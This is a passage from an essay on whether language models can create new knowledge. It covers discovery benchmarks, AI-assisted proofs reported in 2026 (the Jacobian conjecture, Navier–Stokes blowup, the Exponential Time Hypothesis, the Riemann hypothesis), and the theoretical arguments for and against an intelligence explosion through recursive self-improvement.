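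Tests with invented rules avoid the memory problem and can be used on even the latest models. In one small experiment from the same paper, the data contained a term, 0.4 sin 3x, that the existing theory did not include. In each of three runs, a model proposed eight extra terms, and the acceptance test passed two to five of them. The proposals included sin πx, sin 2πx and sin 3.7x but never sin 3x, although an ordinary curve-fitting program could have found the 3. When the leftover data were pure noise, the test passed none of the proposals. The model thus identified roughly the right kind of term, but it seems to have drawn its guesses from familiar formulas instead of fitting the number to the data.

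Balani and Panda describe a larger test, InAbHyD, in which a model has to find the simplest hypothesis that explains observations in an invented world. Models do reasonably well when the world is simple and much worse when it is complex, even after reinforcement learning. These tests measure abduction from evidence more cleanly than historical tests do, but researchers tell the model that there is a hidden rule to find, a hint Einstein didn't have.

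### Discovery as missing probability

A third kind of test uses results published after a model's training, which the model cannot have read. Uzunoglu and colleagues combine such a test with a theory of how much a model should be able to discover. The theory starts from a statistical rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Turing. If one statement is removed at random from a collection of N statements, it is new to the rest of the collection only if it appeared exactly once. So the chance that the next statement will be new is roughly the share of statements seen once, written $\hat\mu$. If 2,000 of 10,000 statements appear once, the next statement has about a 20% chance of being a true statement that the collection lacks.

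Kalai and Vempala used this rule to show why models hallucinate. A model whose probabilities match the frequency of new facts has to produce unseen statements, and most of those are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues add the frontier of plausible ones. Let α and β be the lowest and highest chances that a frontier statement is true, ρ the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, and c the model's calibration error. Leaving out terms that are negligible for large collections in which true statements are rare, the probability d that the model produces a discovery satisfies

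$$\alpha(1-\rho)(\hat\mu-c)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\beta(\hat\mu+c)$$

If $\hat\mu$ = 0.2, c = 0.02, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, between 1% and 11% of the model's statements should be discoveries. But nobody knows how to measure α and β for a real science.

Within the frontier, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods still depends on how likely the model's statements are to be true. A model that keeps to statements with a 90% chance of being true makes nine discoveries per falsehood, but they will be the least surprising ones, because ambitious guesses are wrong more often, as they are when people make them.

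For the materials test, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 20 billion and 12 billion parameters, on a database of materials as it stood in November 2024. The models' original training data ended in mid-2024. The researchers then asked the models for the formulas of materials added to the database between November 2024 and September 2025. They varied how many training examples came from a combination of elements that appeared only once. Within 16 attempts, the larger model found the exact formula of 21.3% of the new materials when no examples came from such combinations, and 27.8% when all of them did.

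These discoveries are modest, because the prompt named the elements, described the desired properties and gave the crystal structure with the elements hidden, so the model mostly had to work out the proportions. When the prompt named only the elements, the model found 13.9%. The model also learned from reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026 that could have known about the later materials. A leak of this kind can't easily explain the trend, because the trend also appeared before the models saw any of this reasoning.

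In the genetics test, the models were given a DNA sequence of 200 bases and a desired activity in three types of human cell, and had to name the single edit that would produce that activity. Again, they found more of the edits when more of their training sequences were unlike any others. The data came from October 2024, after the models' cutoffs, but the researchers split them at random into training and test sets. The test therefore shows that the models could apply what they had learned to similar new sequences, but it did not require them to go beyond what the field already knew.

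Uzunoglu and colleagues found that more one-of-a-kind examples led to more discoveries even when the variety of the training set was held constant, so the effect isn't just due to variety. Training on the same examples three or five times made calibration worse, which removed the effect, as the theory predicts.

The main result only partly fits the theory. According to the theory, more one-of-a-kind facts should increase both discoveries and falsehoods. This happened on held-out materials from the 2024 database. On the materials from 2025, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were already unseen, whatever the training set. Discoveries rose there because true answers replaced some false ones, which the bounds do not explain. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the different results to how much the new materials differed from the earlier ones. That is plausible, but forecasting future science always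 involves such a change.

If the theory is broadly right, losing rare facts through model collapse would also make a successor model less likely to find something new.

The theory barely applies to relativity. It assumes a fixed set of possible statements and defines a discovery as a true statement that known facts already make somewhat plausible. Zahavy argues that no facts pointed to the equivalence principle in 1907, which would put it outside the frontier.

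### When a failure would mean something

Misra's claim is universal, so one clean success would refute it. Failures can't prove it, but they can make it more or less likely, depending on what else the model can do.

If Zahavy is right, a model should derive general relativity when given Einstein's assumptions and fail without them. A model that fails in both cases is too weak for the test, and today's historical-cutoff models would almost certainly fail in both. The threshold for a decisive test is therefore better defined by whether a model can reliably derive the theory from those assumptions than by its number of parameters. Current models with no historical cutoff probably can, but it would be hard to show that they weren't remembering the derivation. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that such models have already contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing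 problem in algebra.

Nearly every physicist in 1907 could read the same journals as Einstein but missed the equivalence principle, so we should expect a model as good as an ordinary physicist to miss it too. Even if a model fails in all of 1,000 independent attempts, its chance of success on each could still be as high as about 0.3%. A convincing test would need many attempts at many discoveries, from ones that several scientists made independently within a few years to ones that seem to have depended on a single person. If a model regularly made the easier discoveries but never the harder ones, that would be good evidence that it lacks an ability.

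Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model struggled with long derivations, so training on historical text alone may not be enough. Reinforcement learning could help, since a historical-cutoff model could practise on mathematics known by 1905 while a proof checker graded its work. This would require no more historical text, but the trainers would have to keep later mathematics out of the exercises and the checker's library.

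## Have language models produced knowledge that no person had?

A discovery that nobody has made yet can't leak into a model's training data, so using one as a test avoids the main weakness of historical tests. In 2026, language models helped make several new discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

| Month | Result | Open since | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Direct calculation |
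| August | Elliptic curves of rank at least 30 and 31 | 2024, when the record reached 29 | Direct calculation |
| September | Fluid equations that produce infinite speeds under a smooth force | 2000, as a prize problem | Lean |
| October | A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | About 2001 | Lean |
| November | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Lean and several independent checkers |

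All of these are truths that people wanted to know but did not. They differ in how much of the work people did and in whether finding them required a new idea.

### Discoveries that a calculation can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas, such as the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes the original. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

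A single polynomial map with a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Such a map was hard to find for 87 years, but anyone with algebra software can check one. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, thanked a friend for asking about the problem and thanked the company's model Fable for working on it during the World Cup final.

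The elliptic-curve records are just as easy to check, but they depend more on earlier human work. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. The rank is roughly the number of independent rational points needed to calculate all the others. In a fairly simple prompt, reprinted in Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, asked Claude for the coefficients of a curve and the x-coordinates of 30 independent points on it. Within days they had curves of rank at least 30 and 31.

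Other people joined the search with AI tools. By November they had examined about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026). All the record curves came from a technique Noam Elkies of Harvard introduced in 2006, which finds high-rank curves by taking suitable slices of a particular surface. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has since found several other surfaces that work about as well.

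Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks settling this will take a new idea. Lewis Combes, another member of that team, had half expected a new record every week after the first two, which would have suggested that someone had a method for reaching any rank, but that did not happen. The curves are new facts, but so far they seem to have come from a very large search using a method that a person invented.

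### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ describes the flow carrying itself along, and mathematicians suspected that it could make speeds grow without limit. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then at time t it equals 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The question for fluids was whether a smooth flow under a smooth force can blow up in this way or whether viscosity always prevents it.

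On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can occur, and Scientific American reports that Lean certified it. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work by a single agent.

The dispute is about where the method came from. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing flows that blow up under an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University built on their work, with help from language models, and proved blowup for three related sets of equations. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a post about these results on the blog What's new, that experts now widely expected blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force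 too.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it, and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Buckmaster also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck calls this "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

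The theorem was new whoever is right, but the dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve, since being told which method to try can save most of the search. Even by OpenAI's account, people chose the problem and paid for the computing. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a set of mathematics problems after rumours that Anthropic was close to solving one of the most famous.

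### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better evidence that a model can find the main idea itself. The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A formula lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false meets them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. Clever algorithms do better, but the hypothesis held that there is some constant δ > 0 for which no algorithm can always finish within

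$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps. To refute it, one needs an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The square root of n is one example of such an exponent. For 10,000 variables, it would reduce 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, which is still far too many to run.

OpenAI announced an algorithm of this kind on October 26. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found it on October 16 and the Lean check followed the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the written paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis.

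Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Anthropic gives the same date, October 16. If the two companies worked independently, this suggests that the best models could in practice find the result by then, and that neither company merely got lucky.

People did supply the question. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT had argued for years that it might be false, so a model that tried to refute it was following a published suggestion. All three are organising a review of the proofs, and OpenAI has agreed to give them its raw data, which should make it clearer what the model did alone.

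### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeta function, which equals $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ where that sum converges and extends to other complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says, every s at which the function is zero has real part 1/2. This controls how evenly the primes are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard estimate of it. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657,

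$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. The formula guarantees that the error there is less than about 1.1 million, and it similarly limits the error for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions. To check that the code proved the right statement, the Lean community compared Alpöge's version of the hypothesis with the definition in the Mathlib library and found that they matched. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mint's *Two separate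 maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the community also ran other checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a wrong argument.

Claude did this with guidance from Alpöge, who had prepared for the problem since his student days. He describes finding a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes him as saying that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting" and that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

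The starting point was a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement about finite number systems. Stepanov's method bounds the number N of solutions to an equation. One constructs a nonzero polynomial of degree d that is zero at every solution, and at least m times over at each. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

$$mN \le d, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

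If a polynomial has degree 1,000 and every solution is a tenfold zero of it, there are at most 100 solutions. The method uses derivatives to show that the zeros repeat, but whole numbers have no derivatives.

The new proof replaces them with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Accounts differ on who found the chain. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found it and Claude worked out how long it had to be, while Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with the chain. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He has not published his prompts or the amount of computing used, so nobody else can settle the question.

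The proof also followed two partial results from AI. Anthropic announced in August that Claude, drawing on decades of human work, had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Then OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero has a real part above some fixed number below 1. The number is 7/8 in one manuscript and 11/12 in another. Earlier techniques by the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to that proof (kwnorton, 2026, *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*). Jonathan Keating of Oxford still considers the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" (Hindustan Times, *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*).

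### How often do models succeed?

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often models fail, because companies choose which results to announce. OpenAI's release of October 6 gives a better indication. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

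The 9.3% figure counts partial progress as well as complete solutions, and it depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were. It also doesn't show how many problems the model would solve with more attempts. If every problem had a 9.3% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, ten attempts would solve about 62% of them. If the model always solved the same 9.3% and never solved the rest, ten attempts would add nothing. The actual result would presumably fall between these two.

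Some of the results may also be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). That very low error rate includes only the errors that somebody caught within a day. About 45% of the papers have computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so people have to check the other roughly 400 by reading them.

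For most of these problems, people seem only to have chosen the problem and written the prompt. But OpenAI says that the work on the zeta function departed from its standard procedure, and someone edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it readable. Even so, a 9% rate on open problems is hard to reconcile with the view that a model can only return what people already knew.

### A discovery in biology that is harder to judge

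In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported in early October that nobody yet knew what the system does. A program can confirm that certain genes sit together in many genomes, but finding out what they do takes laboratory work.

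Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

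If both are right, the agents found something that was missing from Claude's training data but that a few people in Copenhagen already knew. Uzunoglu and colleagues' definition would count that as a discovery, even though it wasn't new to everyone. It would still show that the agents could do what a research team had done. It would show less if people steered the search towards the right genes, and only a record of the instructions they gave the agents could settle whether they did. This case is much weaker evidence than the proofs, because whether Lean accepts a proof does not depend on how it was found.

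### New concepts or new combinations?

A checked proof can rely entirely on old ideas. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement. This suggests that the key ideas were close to what specialists already knew, though a new idea can also look simple once somebody has had it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to read, but mathematicians have made some progress. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an account by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who explains the main argument in 15 steps. The argument links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians had studied since the nineteenth century. One central step builds objects that are divisible by a high power of some number but cannot be very large. For comparison,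 a nonzero whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be at least 1,048,576, so showing that it is smaller gives a contradiction.

On this reading, the proof combines known objects in a way nobody expected. That description may understate its importance, because some of the best human ideas have been connections of this kind, and the step from Stepanov's derivatives to theta lifts could become a concept that others build on. An early sign that it can be reused came on November 29, when the company Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of other number systems. However, its proof assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published ones.

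The proof is also getting easier to study. Within five days, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude had cut it to 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of its original length.

Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth before anyone understands it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects some of their reactions. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Radziwiłł objects that the purpose of mathematics is to explain why something is true, and that this proof doesn't. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo makes a similar complaint about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, saying that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind it, which is often worth more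 than the solution. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) that a company could solve a problem with enormous computing power, keep the process private, and add almost nothing to mathematics.

These are good reasons to want more from AI mathematics. But they mostly concern what people learn from a result, and a result can be new even if nobody understands why it is true.

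Choosing a question may be a separate ability from answering it. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, told reporters that machines are much better at solving problems than at posing important ones, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*. A mathematician writing in Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors first had to ask whether that was possible, and the writer doubts that current models would have asked.

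Claude's work in August is a partial counterexample. Someone asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it instead produced a theorem about the proportion of zeros. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Sutherland says this showed that AI is "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", as well as solving the specific problems people give it. But mathematicians had been improving results on that proportion for decades, so Claude moved from one established question to another.

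It is harder to test whether a model has produced a new framework. In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with its circular orbits, predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older one. An automatic check that rewarded accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model, even though it was the better idea. None of the 2026 results clearly replaces an existing framework. That is consistent with Misra's view that models can connect known results creatively but cannot create a new physics, but also with the possibility that models can produce new frameworks and nobody has yet recognised one.

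### What is left of the sceptical argument

Each of these proofs was sampled from some model's distribution, so in that sense the second premise of the sceptical argument holds. But the assumption that usually comes with it, that such a sample can contain only what people already knew, is false. The best models can now, in practice, produce some important truths that no person had found.

Producing new knowledge in mathematics takes search rather than new information. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* distinguishes the proof checker Lean, which applies fixed rules of logic, from the model, which works by statistical guesswork. Lean can reject a bad proof but can't supply a good one, so its role doesn't make the discoveries any less new.

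These results provide little evidence against the third premise, that a successor gains nothing from training on its predecessor's writing. No model's parameters changed when Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A later model might train on the proof, but these results don't show whether that would make the model better at anything except repeating it. AlphaProof did improve by training on proofs that it had found and Lean had accepted, but it practised on millions of problems, and it did not matter whether anyone already knew the answers.

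A direct test would train one copy of a model on its checked discoveries and another on the same amount of existing mathematics, then give both the same unsolved problems. Claude's progress from a partial result in August to the full proof in November is not a substitute for this test, because the model and the amount of computing may have changed in between, and in November an expert who had prepared for the problem for years was choosing the direction.

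## How do intelligence-explosion theorists say the bootstrap would work?

The theorists who first predicted an intelligence explosion expected machines to design better machines, so their argument doesn't depend on whether a model improves by training on its own proofs.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than any person could. Since people would have designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good did not try to describe the later machines ("who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"). But he expected an artificial neural network in the first one to handle most of the problem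 of meaning, so its builders might not need a detailed theory of semantics. Language models handle meaning in much this way, though Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 was far too early.

Being better than people at designing machines guarantees only one improvement. For the process to continue, each new machine must be able to design one better than itself.

### Chalmers and the extendible method

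The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in a form that shows where it could fail. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
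2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step is qualified with "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, shortage or deliberate decision stops the work. To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

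The second premise requires that people make AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation may not be either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation isn't any more intelligent. Chalmers thinks machine learning is extendible, because developers could improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

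Chalmers assumes that more learning will bring more intelligence, and the sceptical argument about training data is an objection to that assumption. If a language model can at best match the distribution of human text, training on that text resembles emulating a brain, and a better fit makes the model's output more like what people already write.

Chalmers also argues that a method that can't be extended may still produce AI that helps people find one that can. Emulated brains, for instance, could help if they were run on faster hardware or in large groups. The same would apply to language models stuck at the level of good human researchers, because developers could run many copies of them to work on a different kind of AI. To rebut this argument, a sceptic has to show that the models' limit lies below the level of a competent researcher, or that more researchers would not help.

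For the third premise, Chalmers gives a version that doesn't assume there is a single quantity called intelligence. Let G(x) be system x's score for some ability, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest score among the systems that x could create. The ability is self-amplifying if people can create a system that scores higher than they do and if, whenever a later system a scores higher than b,

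$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

If the first system beats people by a factor of δ, it can create a successor that beats it by at least the same factor. If each successor does the same, the score after n generations is at least $\delta^n$ times the human level. With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes at most 49 generations.

Chalmers also describes a separate "speed explosion". If designing each generation takes two years of thinking, and each generation thinks twice as fast as the last, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physics rules out an infinite series, as Chalmers acknowledges. The 49th generation would already have to run about 280 trillion times as fast as the first. But he sees little reason to think human brains are close to the physical limits.

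### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a model trained to predict human text isn't limited to human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, from 2023, he asks the reader to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet. Some page probably lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply, but the predictor is given the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have ten digits, there are about 400 million candidates, so a model that can't factor has a loss of roughly 29 bits on the first prime. A model that can factor has a loss of at most one bit, because it doesn't know which prime the writer put first.

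Other text records real events. A chemist who writes up an experiment has seen the result, but a model has to predict it, which requires some knowledge of chemistry. Sutskever's point about the murder mystery applies here too, except that nature determines the result instead of a novelist.

Yudkowsky is right that the training objective doesn't cap a model at human ability, but that doesn't mean training will reach or pass that level. A network does a limited amount of computation before each token, so its loss will stay high on calculations with very large numbers. A model may also learn to predict well without writing well. If it continues a paper by a mediocre chemist, the best-fitting continuation is also mediocre, even if the model could have predicted the results better than the chemist. Getting it to use that ability takes a different training objective, such as a reward for correct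 answers.

### How much a filter can add

Gwern argued in an essay on AI cannibalism that choosing among a model's outputs adds information. In a January 2025 forum comment, Gwern described how this could bootstrap a language model, suggesting that much of the point of a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 is to make training data for the next one. When the model reaches the right answer after a long session, developers can cut out the dead ends and train its successor on the clean solution.

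On this account, a loop can go as far as its filter, computing power and supply of outside data allow. The computing power needed rises steeply, because each extra bit of selection doubles the number of attempts, and 20 bits takes about a million attempts.

It is hard to make up for a poor judge by generating more passages. Suppose the quality of a model's passages follows a bell curve. A perfect judge choosing the best of 1,024 will, on average, pick one about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain is half that. Even with a million passages to choose from, this judge gains only about 2.4 standard deviations, which a perfect judge could get from about 80 passages.

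### The loop through research

The theorists' main reply to the sceptic is that an AI system can improve the training method without learning from its own prose. It can propose a change, write the code, run the experiment and keep the change if it works, so the experiment serves as the external check. The successor may then train on the same human text as before, with a better method.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that this kind of work suits current models even better than mathematics does. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that models are starting to automate proof but have given very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. In mathematics, a new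 concept can be worth more than a long list of settled conjectures, but AI companies mainly want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they don't need a theory of why it works.

Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Other researchers had already found that attention, which lets a network draw directly on distant parts of a text, helped to train networks in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, it was the sort of combination of existing ideas that models are now good at finding. But this judgement relies on hindsight, because anyone who knows about the transformer also knows which of the many ideas around in 2015 were worth combining.

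In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel addresses Cindy Wu's objection that a system can't raise a score until someone has defined one it can't cheat, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel's best answer is the loss on text held out from training, which developers already use to compare pretraining methods. Other suggestions are how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Today's models trained only on text from before a historical cutoff date do badly on school science, so passing that last test is a long way off.

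Held-out loss is a good check, but it is much slower than Lean, because finding out whether a method works in a large model may require training one. It also measures only how well a model predicts text like the sample, so it can miss abilities that are rarely needed to predict that text.

Wu also argues that progress depends on data, which AI researchers can't simply invent. Patel, with Princeton student Jerry Han, commissioned a study of public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data contributed more to progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which AI systems could plausibly learn to do. This supports the view that developers can get much more out of the text they have. However, public datasets don't include the problems and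 answers that companies pay specialists to write, so the study may understate how much still depends on people.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the term refers to. The question is fair, because a company's whole process improves in this loop, including its staff, computers and successive models. The answer affects what we should call the loop, but not how fast it could go.

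### The return on each improvement

A loop through research can work and still fizzle out. Yudkowsky made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013. An AI system can invest some of its cognitive work in a better design, which gives it more cognitive work to invest. What happens next depends on how the return changes from one round to the next:

| Gain in successive generations | Total after 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
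|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times | 117 times | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | No limit, but a hundredfold gain takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

Chalmers uses the last pattern to illustrate diminishing returns, which he considers perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He still thinks a 10% gain in ability is likely to lead to a larger gain in the next generation, because small differences between people lead to large differences in what they design. He points out that Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing important. This is thin evidence, because Turing had decades of work in mathematical logic to build on, and most people as clever as Turing did not invent anything comparable.

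Yudkowsky used evolution to argue that the returns on better brains may not have fallen much as brains improved. Natural selection turned ape brains into human brains within a few million years, apparently without needing increasingly strong selection. But natural selection does not get better at designing brains as the brains improve, so we can infer little from this comparison about a loop in which the designer improves too. Yudkowsky called the subject an open problem.

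The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improvement would bring diminishing returns. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By one estimate he cites, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Speeding up one part of a process also helps only until another part becomes the bottleneck. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

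The chess example depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument for an explosion has the same difficulty, because choosing a different measure of intelligence can turn an explosion into steady growth.

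The evidence about chips is stronger, but it fits either outcome. Chips kept getting denser at a roughly exponential rate because the number of researchers grew fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In an AI research loop, progress produces more and better researchers. The outcome depends on whether it produces them faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Critics raised similar doubts about current AI research in 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports Ramez Naam's argument that models can automate only short pieces of research and that faster progress will take exponentially more computing and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, although progress has sped up. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects models to become central to their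 own development but thinks that adding more agents and computing brings more and more repetition and waste. He therefore expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential.

### Does intelligence need an environment to match?

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to the idea that a mind can raise its own intelligence at all. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. People solve most problems with the help of books, tools and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. He added that science already improves itself by producing better instruments and methods, yet it has advanced at a fairly steady pace while using ever more people and money.

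Yudkowsky replied the same year that the brain makes an enormous difference even when the environment stays the same. A chimpanzee that grows up among people does not learn to do science. People went to the Moon with brains that evolved on the savanna, so a mind can be effective far outside the environment that shaped it. He also argued that the steady pace of science is a poor guide to self-improvement, because scientists' tools got better while their brains hardly changed.

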